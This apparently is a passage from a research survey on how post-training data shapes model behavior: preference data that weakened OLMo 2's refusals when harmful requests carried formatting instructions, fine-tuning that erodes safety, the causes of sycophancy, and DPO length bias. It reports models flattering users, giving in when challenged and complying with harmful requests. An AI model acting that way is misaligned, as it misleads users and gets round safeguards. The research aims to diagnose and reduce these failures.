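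The labels in preference data also affect refusals. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared labels from a set of rules with labels from a judge model, using 465 preference pairs. The trained model refused 40.5 percent of benign prompts with the rule-based labels and 45.6 percent with the judge's. That difference is far larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which was about 0.4 points. The model refused about 85 percent of toxic prompts with either set of labels.

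### How preference data weakened refusals in OLMo 2

Preference training can undo part of what a model learned from the SFT data. Tülu 3's safety score fell during DPO from 93.1 to 87.2 for the 8B model and from 94.4 to 89.0 for the 70B model. Sun and colleagues saw safety-related values fall at the same stage in Olmo 3. For OLMo 2, the preceding Ai2 family, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire traced one such loss to particular preference data and tested the result by retraining.

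After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests if the user attached an instruction about the length, tone or format of the answer. The SFT checkpoint refused these requests with or without the instruction, and the DPO checkpoint still refused them without it. On one prompt, the share of responses that complied rose from 0 percent before DPO to 95 percent after it. The same change was larger in the 32B model.

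The experiment had four steps:

1. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and Xiao and Aranguri attached one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept the 150 prompts on which only the DPO checkpoint gave a harmful response, and only with the instructions attached.
2. They ranked all 378,000 preference pairs in three ways: by the activation difference score (their "probe", built from the 150 prompts), by the gradient score LESS and by a judge model's toxicity ratings.
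3. They removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped the chosen and rejected responses in them, and ran DPO again from the SFT checkpoint.
4. They tested each new model on 120 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. All 120 combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini scored 100 responses to each.

To check the probe, they also added its direction to the SFT checkpoint's activations. The model then began to comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present, so the direction seems specific to this behavior.

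| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 pairs with the highest probe scores | 63% | Slightly more over-refusal |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 78% | Slightly more over-refusal, small loss on GSM8K |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four models | 84% | No significant change on GSM8K |

The 30,000 pairs are 8 percent of the data. At that size, the probe's selection reduced the behavior more than the judge's or the gradient score's, but at the smallest size tested, both of those did better than the probe's. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the prompt was harmful, the chosen response complied and the rejected response refused.

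Swapping should have a larger effect than removal because a removed pair stops pushing the model toward compliance, while a swapped pair pushes it toward refusal. If the effects added up, swapping would reduce the behavior twice as much as removal and eliminate it. Swapping reduced it by only 78 percent, so some of the compliance must come from other pairs, or the effects of the pairs depend on one another.

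Scoring the data cost $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient score and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include the cost of finding the 150 prompts, which required generating and grading about 3.2 million responses (100 from each checkpoint to each of 8,000 requests, both with and without formatting instructions). The gradient score used the same prompts, but the judge didn't need them, so it might be the cheapest option for a developer starting from scratch.

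### Why the four models matter

The 84 percent reduction came from removing data by source, meaning the model that wrote the response. Xiao and Aranguri picked the four models, out of 20, with the highest percentage of their chosen responses among the top-ranked pairs, and removed every pair that included a response from any of the four. Because they removed these pairs regardless of content, the experiment tests the contribution of a group of sources, as leave-one-out retraining does.

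A developer could use such a result before generating any data by leaving certain models out of the pool. Which models to leave out is less clear, because each ranking method gave a different list. The most effective list came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with each of the 150 prompts separately and takes the closest match. The 84 percent figure is the best of several attempts, so it may overstate what the same list would achieve in another run.

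Removing models is also a much blunter change than removing 30,000 pairs. If all 20 models contributed equally, a pair of responses from two different models would involve at least one of the four with probability

$$1-\frac{16}{20}\cdot\frac{15}{19}\approx 0.37.$$

That would be about 139,000 pairs, nearly five times as many as the filter removed, so the appropriate comparison is with removing a random 37 percent of the data, or four random models.

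### How a curated dataset comes to reward compliance

Ai2 built OLMo 2's preference data in much the same way as Tülu 3's, using the answer GPT-4o rated highest as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated answers on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness.

A rubric that rates responses on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness doesn't consistently favor refusals. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a user asks for a harmful answer of no more than 50 words. A refusal might get 5 out of 5 for honesty and truthfulness but 1 for helpfulness and instruction-following, which averages 3. A compliant answer within the word limit might get 4 on every criterion and win. GPT-4o's actual choices included both refusals and compliant answers. In some of OLMo 2's pairs, the chosen response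 refuses and the rejected one complies.

Choosing the best of several answers makes the problem worse. Suppose each model in the pool complies with a certain kind of harmful request 20 percent of the time, the procedure samples four answers, and the judge always prefers compliance. The probability that at least one answer complies is $1-0.8^4=0.59$. In some of these cases the rejected answer also complies, so about 52 percent of the pairs reward compliance over refusal, even though 80 percent of the answers are refusals. A few permissive models in the pool can therefore have a large effect, which would explain why removing four of them worked so well.

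A different judge would probably not have solved this. When Lambert and colleagues had five judge models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, the resulting models' safety scores ranged only from 61.6 to 62.8. The rubric and the available responses seem to matter more than the choice of judge.

The rubric may also explain why formatting instructions in particular made models comply. In Tülu 3's preference mixture for the 8B model, 35 percent of the pairs come from the three sources built around precise instructions. A model could learn from such data to treat an explicit constraint as a cue to obey. One result from OLMo 2 weakens this explanation. Xiao and Aranguri had the judge look for pairs that rewarded both toxicity and instruction-following, and removing those pairs worked no better than removing pairs that rewarded toxicity alone.

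Olmo 3's preference data contains the same kind of pair. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that DPO on this data made four models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The training also reduced over-refusal, so part of the change was a general shift toward answering. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, many of the pairs responsible have a prompt that uses a fictional setting to excuse a harmful request and a chosen response that complies.

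### Can harmless data weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals when no training example rewards harm. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with first showing this in 2023, when fine-tuning aligned models on the Alpaca instruction data lowered their refusal rates. In 2024, other researchers found the same after fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on GSM8K. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that another 2024 study searched harmless datasets for the most damaging examples, which tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats.

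*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides the proposed explanations of why refusals weaken into model-centric and data-centric ones. In the model-centric explanations, safety training is superficial, affecting mainly the first few tokens of a response or relatively few of the model's weights, so later training easily overrides it. The data-centric explanations attribute the weakening to properties of the new data, such as their content or similarity to the safety data.

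Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless data weaken refusals when they contain answers to prompts the model would initially have refused. The model then learns to replace refusals with answers, and this can carry over to harmful requests. To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 100 harmless answers, paired with four different versions of the prompts. Before training, the model refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent of the prompts in the four versions. After training on each version, its average harmfulness on a separate set of harmful requests was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after training on the same answers with the original prompts. Each version had only one training run, but the answers were identical, so they alone can't explain the differences.

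Initial refusals were not sufficient, though, because the model kept refusing harmful requests if it could learn a narrow rule for the exceptions. The responses in these data are also entirely harmless, so scoring their toxicity would not identify the data. That requires comparing each training response with what the model would have said before training.

This finding complicates the use of contrasting prompts to reduce over-refusal, because a harmless request that looks like a jailbreak, paired with a helpful answer, is the same kind of example. WildJailbreak and CoCoNot also include harmful requests that the model learns to decline, which should make it less likely to learn to always answer. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* reports a small loss of safety, which suggests that this protection is good but incomplete.

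### Does any further training have the same effect?

If any additional training weakens refusals, it makes little sense to blame a particular dataset. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) provides the best evidence for this objection. In it, Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on random Alpaca examples and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

| Training data | Weights trained | Unsafe answers | MMLU |
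|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.2% | 68.6 |
| 100 examples | All | 75.4% | 55.0 |
| 100 examples | LoRA adapter | 2.4% | 68.2 |
| 5,000 examples | All | 71.2% | 28.0 |
| 5,000 examples | LoRA adapter | 44.8% | 65.3 |

Training all weights on 100 ordinary examples removed most refusals. Dolly had a similar effect, raising unsafe answers to 66.9 percent. Qwen2.5 7B also lost its refusals with both datasets. A version of the Llama model first trained on 10,000 extra refusal examples still went from 0 to 59.6 percent unsafe answers.

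Guo and colleagues then tested whether the choice of examples mattered. One method ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful training data. The 100 least similar examples led to 52.7 percent unsafe answers, compared with 76.2 percent for 100 random ones. A second selection method led to 66.7 percent. Both methods reduced the damage, but more than half of the answers were still unsafe.

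These results apply to rather harsh training, with a learning rate ten times the one Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3's 8B model. Besides refusing less, the model lost 13.6 points on MMLU after 100 examples, and after 5,000 its score was close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. With a LoRA adapter, 100 random examples left both refusals and MMLU scores almost unchanged.

That also reconciles this study with the four-version experiment by Wang, Hu and colleagues, who used a LoRA adapter and found that ordinary Alpaca examples did not weaken refusals. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and both found that 100 ordinary examples do little damage when the changes to the weights are limited. Under those conditions, the type of data makes a clear difference. When training alters all the weights aggressively, almost any harmless data weakens refusals. A LoRA adapter only delays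 this loss if training on ordinary data continues, as the 44.8 percent in the last row of the table shows.

The lost refusals are easy to restore. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Making the model begin its response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" required no retraining and cut unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the version with 10,000 extra refusal examples. The fine-tuned model could evidently still recognize harmful requests but was less likely to start a refusal.

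This helps explain why harmless data weaken refusals so little inside a mixture. Removing Tülu 3's 334,000 math examples raised the safety score by only 0.4 points, less than we would expect if harmless data always eroded refusals. The mixture supplies refusals throughout training, whereas Alpaca and Dolly weakened refusals when models were trained on them after safety training had ended, with no refusal examples included.

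## Does sycophancy come from preference data?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like agreement, so when they compare two responses, they sometimes pick the agreeable one over the correct one. A reward model learns this preference from their choices, and preference training then produces an assistant that agrees too readily. Much of the evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all five were sycophantic. For example, the assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions when challenged.

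To find out whether human choices reward this, Sharma and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big),$$

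where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters. The model predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices correctly. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful responses.

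An agreeable response is also truthful when the user is right, so the weights on agreement and truthfulness both count in its favor. When the user is wrong, the two weights favor different responses, and the agreeable one has the advantage only if the weight on agreement is larger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formalizes this idea by identifying a form of labeler bias that predicts when a learned reward will favor agreement over correctness.

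Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic response above a brief correction 95 percent of the time. The sycophantic response usually scored below a correction with an explanation, but it scored higher 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The 95 percent figure probably overstates how much the reward model favors agreement. Each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 samples according to another reward model, while the brief corrections gave no details, so the reward model may have been favoring detail.

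Some forms of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning against this reward model, but using it to choose the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses reduced two of the three forms measured. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues suggest that pretraining and SFT contribute too.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its later, more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened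 its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This is the best-known case that fits the usual explanation, but it is weak evidence about any one dataset. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the changes may have caused the problem only in combination. Alternatively, individual changes may have raised sycophancy unnoticed, because OpenAI's release process didn't test for it. Users in a small trial liked the update, and OpenAI gave that result more weight than some testers' impression that something was slightly off.

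### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If preference training causes sycophancy, a model should become noticeably more sycophantic at that stage. Yang and colleagues tested this on Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, a small open model from Hugging Face. They used three benchmarks:

- **SycEval** asks math and medical questions and argues for a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong.
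- **Perez** presents a user with a stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of responses that side with the user, so 50 percent is neutral.
- **ELEPHANT** asks for personal advice and similar help. The score averages how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's framing.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
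|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
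| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every comparison, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and SFT.

The 92 percent figure makes the case look stronger than it is, because the base models already side with the user about 72 percent of the time on Perez. Tülu 3's score then rose by 21.4 points, of which SFT contributed 12.7 and preference training 7.2. For Olmo 3, SFT contributed 8.0 points, preference training 2.2 and the final reinforcement learning stage 11.7. That last stage includes open-ended chat scored by a judge model, which might have given agreement higher scores, but no one has trained Olmo 3 without the judged prompts to test this.

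The results also differ by benchmark and model. The best evidence that SFT increases sycophancy comes from ELEPHANT. After SFT, Olmo 3 validated users in 84 percent of its responses to open-ended requests for advice, up from 26 percent for the base model (47 percent counting only coherent responses). People did so in 19 percent of theirs. But on SycEval, all three base models were more sycophantic than their SFT versions. At the preference stage, Olmo 3 became more sycophantic on every benchmark, accounting for three of the four increases at that stage.

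The ELEPHANT average leaves out two measures that changed substantially. Both come from a part of the benchmark that uses Reddit posts where other users judged the poster to be in the wrong. On these posts, preference training raised the share of responses that avoided direct guidance from 66 to 84 percent for Olmo 3 and from 67 to 83 percent for Tülu 3. The share of Olmo 3 responses that accepted the poster's framing fell from 88 to 71 percent.

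These three pipelines also barely test the usual explanation, which attributes sycophancy to human taste, because their preference labels come from judge models or from a rule that marks the stronger model's response as preferred. A small effect of preference training here is therefore weak evidence about the effect of labels from people.

### The sycophancy direction

To find out which sources might be responsible, Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in each final model's activations that represents sycophancy. They took 450 Perez questions, each with one lettered answer that agrees with the user ($c^+$) and one that disagrees ($c^-$). For each question $p$, they recorded the activations $a$ at the answer letter and averaged the differences:

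$$v=\frac{1}{450}\sum_{i=1}^{450}\big[a(p_i,c_i^+)-a(p_i,c_i^-)\big].$$

The agreeable answer is A in exactly half the questions, so a general preference for one letter cancels out. They scored training examples as Rosser and Lee's probe does, by projecting each example's average activation onto this direction. They set zero at the average over data sampled from all training stages. A source's score is the mean over up to 400 examples sampled from it.

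Adding the direction to a model's activations should make it more sycophantic. On 20 test prompts, this raised a judge's sycophancy rating from 23 to 50 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. Olmo 3's rating barely changed, from 27 to 28, although subtracting the direction lowered it to 16. Strong steering also made models answer "Agree" on Perez questions where the user disagreed with the statement, so the direction may partly represent saying "agree" rather than siding with the user.

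| Model | Highest-scoring sources, in order |
|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | Summarization, OpenHermes 2.5 (general instructions), rewriting, TableGPT |
| Olmo 3 7B | Persona grade-school math, persona Python, OpenMathInstruct 2, Flan |
| Tülu 3 8B | Persona grade-school math, OpenMathInstruct 2, persona code, CoCoNot |

All of these are SFT sources. Yang and colleagues observe that persona data tend to score high and that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". But a typical example, in which a farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cows, doesn't obviously teach flattery. CoCoNot even teaches models to push back on users. Tülu 3's largest persona source, with about 150,000 math problems, scores below average.

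These rankings may therefore reflect style more than sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found a similar problem: in sycophantic replies, the tokens that most strongly activated its probes followed much the same pattern as those for a random direction, often marking formatting or boilerplate. The ranking can also depend on the checkpoint. When Yang and colleagues repeated the scoring with each base model and its own direction, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 for Olmo 3 but 0.18 for Tülu 3.

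Yang and colleagues also argue that models get much more exposure to sycophancy from SFT than from preference data. The two kinds of data have similar average scores in two of the three families, but the models are trained on many more SFT examples than preference examples, with 43 times as many for SmolLM3, 17 times for Olmo 3 and 7 times for Tülu 3.

This inference depends on summing scores, but a score of zero is only the average of the sampled data. Olmo 3's pretraining text scores $-0.077$ on average. If scores could be summed, training on trillions of tokens of this text should have made the base model disagree strongly with users, yet it sided with them 72 percent of the time.

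Counting examples also treats an SFT response and a preference pair as equivalent, although DPO learns only from the contrast within a pair. The relevant score for preference data is therefore the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. This difference was positive in all three families, averaging between 0.020 and 0.025. It still predicted behavior poorly, since preference training lowered SmolLM3's score on two benchmarks and left the third unchanged.

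Yang and colleagues point out that many SFT responses came from assistants that had already gone through preference training. Sycophancy acquired during SFT could therefore originate in another developer's preference data, which their study can't trace.

### Retraining on different preference pairs

Yang and colleagues did not remove any source and retrain, so their scores do not show what caused the behavior. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) retrained the preference stage and reached a different conclusion. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". They measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

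| Olmo 3 7B | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 12% |
| After the original DPO | 32% |
| After DPO on the Qwen pairs alone | 35% |
| After DPO on the Qwen pairs with chosen and rejected swapped | 0.6% |

The Qwen pairs are the 125,000 pairs, nearly half of the preference data, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Training on another 125,000 pairs, which GPT-4.1 chose from the responses of 23 models, produced less than half of the original increase. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses is the most informative test because the text stays the same, so the 34-point difference must come from which response counts as chosen. The difference is far too large for the random seed to explain.

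The pairs contain almost nothing that resembles the behavior. Only 4 percent of the preference data are conversations with more than one turn, and a text search found just 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact. None of them shows the model wrongly giving in. Instead, Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the two Qwen models. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the model behind the chosen responses writes $y$, and $p_R(y)$ the same for the rejected responses. Given two responses to a prompt, one from each model, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

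$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right).$$

DPO assumes this form, with a reward in place of each log-ratio. The best-fitting reward is therefore $\log(p_C/p_R)$, which favors anything the first model is more likely to write than the second. If this reward carries over to new prompts, it can favor behaviors that appear in no training pair.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers. For each pair, they calculated the ratio of how often the two teachers gave in to challenges. Qwen3 32B, for example, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. The logarithm of this ratio explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Larger, more capable models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect some other difference between the teachers. SFT on the chosen responses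 alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters.

Such a diffuse cause is hard to filter out. Removing up to 60,000 pairs with Goodfire's activation method had little effect on sycophancy, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reports only a slight reduction after removing 30,000 with its own probe.

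Preference training doesn't always have this effect. Tülu 3's original DPO stage slightly reduced how often the model gave in. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's preference prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from the two Qwen models, the model gave in more than twice as often as it had after SFT, so the prompts don't explain the difference.

Preference data therefore cause at least one form of sycophancy in Olmo 3, but not in the way the usual explanation describes. In the Qwen pairs, the larger model's response was always the chosen one, so no labeler had to prefer agreement. The trained model picked up a habit that distinguished the larger model's responses from the smaller model's.

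Both studies found that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic during DPO and that Tülu 3 gave in slightly less often. Olmo 3's increase was 3.3 points on SycEval but 20 points in the tests by Blank and colleagues, perhaps partly because the tests measure different behaviors. Yao and colleagues separated two such behaviors in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable person's. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected afterward. Every post-trained checkpoint gave in to such objections more often than its base model, even when the two had held their answers equally firmly beforehand.

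SycEval's overall score combines these behaviors. Half of its challenges come before the question, as a note that claims to give the answer, and the other half come after the model has answered. Blank and colleagues used only challenges that came after the answer, the kind for which Yao and colleagues found the effect of post-training. Models could therefore give in much more often after answering while SycEval's overall score changed only a little.

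### Do people reward agreement?

None of these retraining experiments used human labels, so they leave open whether human preferences can also teach sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined human labels in three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. They kept the exchanges in which the user made a claim. A judge model rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and separately assessed whether the user's claim was valid.

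| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Agreement isn't always sycophantic, and much of the preference for it appears when the user is right. On valid factual claims, the margin in favor of agreement was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Cases where the user is wrong are more revealing. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own claims, while the other datasets use recruited annotators. But the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who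 votes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak and conclude that it undercuts the simple story that human feedback teaches flattery. However, the size of a preference in the data is a poor guide to its effect on a model, because optimization can amplify a weak preference. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won 1.43 times as often as it lost. If responses differed only in agreement, the model that best balances reward against drift from its starting point would multiply the odds of the agreeable response by $1.43^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty on drift. With $\beta=0.1$, that is a factor of about 35, enough to turn an even split into 97 percent agreement. This calculation is not a forecast, because real responses differ in many other ways and developers stop training well before this optimum. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did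 not train a model on these labels to measure the actual effect.

The researchers did run a training experiment with judge models. They selected 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favor sycophantic responses. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one grading rubric emphasizing it and another emphasizing its opposite. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded responses to users that "validate their views". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

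The models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test responses, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 points. A neutral rubric gave 37.9 percent. The effect was small, but all 20 values shifted behavior in the same direction, and the difference was still growing when training ended. However, the researchers had chosen these values because they expected an effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions. Training on rubrics can therefore increase sycophancy without anyone intending it, but these results don't show how often this happens.

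### What would settle the question?

One retraining experiment could compare the three suspected causes: SFT sources, human taste for agreement, and the models that write the preference responses. It would combine two SFT mixtures with three options for the preference stage. One SFT mixture would lack the sources with the highest sycophancy scores, and the other would lack an equally large random sample. The options for the preference stage would be:

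1. No preference training.
2. DPO on human-labeled pairs, after removing just enough pairs in which the more agreeable response won that agreeable responses win as often as they lose, for valid and invalid claims separately.
3. DPO on the same human-labeled pairs, after removing an equal number at random.

If the high-scoring SFT sources contribute to sycophancy, models trained without them should be less sycophantic than models trained without the random sample. If people's taste for agreement contributes, the third option should produce more sycophancy than the second. If the second and third options produce the same amount, and more than the first, the cause is something else about preference training, perhaps the models that wrote the responses. Repeating the second option with responses from equally sycophantic models would test that explanation.

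The experiment should measure sycophancy in opinions, advice and reactions to pushback separately, since the causes may differ. For Olmo 3, it should also start before midtraining, which already includes a sample of Tülu 3's SFT data.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect and the noise. A difference as large as the 34 points between the original and swapped Qwen pairs would be obvious from one run of each. Detecting the 4.2-point average increase that Yang and colleagues report would take about three runs per condition with noise like that of Tülu 3's 70B SFT, or about 24 with noise like that of the Greek reasoning models.

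## Which data make models write long answers?

Preference training often makes a model's answers longer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO lengthened the answers of Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3, by 39 to 45 percent, depending on model size. There are three possible causes. The chosen responses may be longer than the rejected ones, for example because the stronger model in each pair writes more. The people or models that label the pairs may favor a long response over an equally good short one. Or the training objective may favor length, because the DPO loss adds up a score over every token. Changing the data can remove the first two causes but not the third.

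### How the objective can favor length

The log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y)$ in the DPO loss is a sum over the tokens of a response:

$$h_\theta(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, and an update raises every token's log-ratio by 0.01. The summed log-ratio rises by 4.0 for the chosen response and 2.0 for the rejected one, so the margin grows by 2.0 before scaling by $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.598, although the model has learned nothing about what makes one response better.

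A model can produce this effect by becoming less likely to stop. If its probability of ending the response at each token falls from 2 to 1 percent, every other token becomes about 1 percent more likely, which is a log-ratio of about 0.01 per token. The end marker becomes half as likely in both responses, so its log-ratio cancels. With this lower stopping probability, the model's answers would be twice as long on average.

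When the rejected response is the longer one, the same update shrinks the margin, and the loss pushes toward shorter answers. The two effects cancel at the first step of training if chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, so at that point the objective can only amplify a length gap already in the data.

Length-normalized DPO, the variant that Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3, divides each sum by the length of the response:

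$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left\{\frac{h_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{h_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right\}\right)\right]$$

In the example, both averages rise by 0.01 and the margin doesn't change.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the sums and add a length penalty. Their model maximizes $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$ instead of the reward $r(x,y)$ alone, where $\alpha$ is the price of one token. Solving for the reward as in ordinary DPO now leaves an extra term $\alpha|y|$, and the loss becomes

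$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\{h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\}+\alpha\{|y_w|-|y_l|\}\big)\Big].$$

The length term acts as a penalty despite its plus sign because it changes how much the model learns from each pair. DPO weights a pair by $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the quantity inside the outer $\sigma$. With $\alpha=0.01$, a pair whose chosen response is 200 tokens longer starts at $z=2$ and gets a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5. A pair whose chosen response is 200 tokens shorter gets 0.88. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

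### Early evidence from reward models and DPO

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied response length in RLHF with a separate reward model. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions; Stack, where upvotes ranked technical answers; and RLCD, where a model wrote the better and worse responses under different instructions.

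| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Tokens per answer before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Tokens per answer after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Same correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Tokens per answer after RLHF, balanced data | – | 148 | 82 |

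Singhal and colleagues calculated the fourth row by sorting answers by length into 20-token bins and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, nearly all the reward gain came from moving to longer answers.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. In comparisons by simulated judges, the resulting models beat the SFT model about as often as ordinary RLHF models did (56 percent of the time versus 58 on WebGPT, 59 versus 58 on Stack, and 64 versus 63 on RLCD). Any preference for longer answers among the judges doesn't fully explain this. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer answers than the length-trained model did, averaging 141 tokens versus 118, but won only 48 percent of comparisons. They suspect that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model prevented repetitive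 padding, so the model had to become more descriptive.

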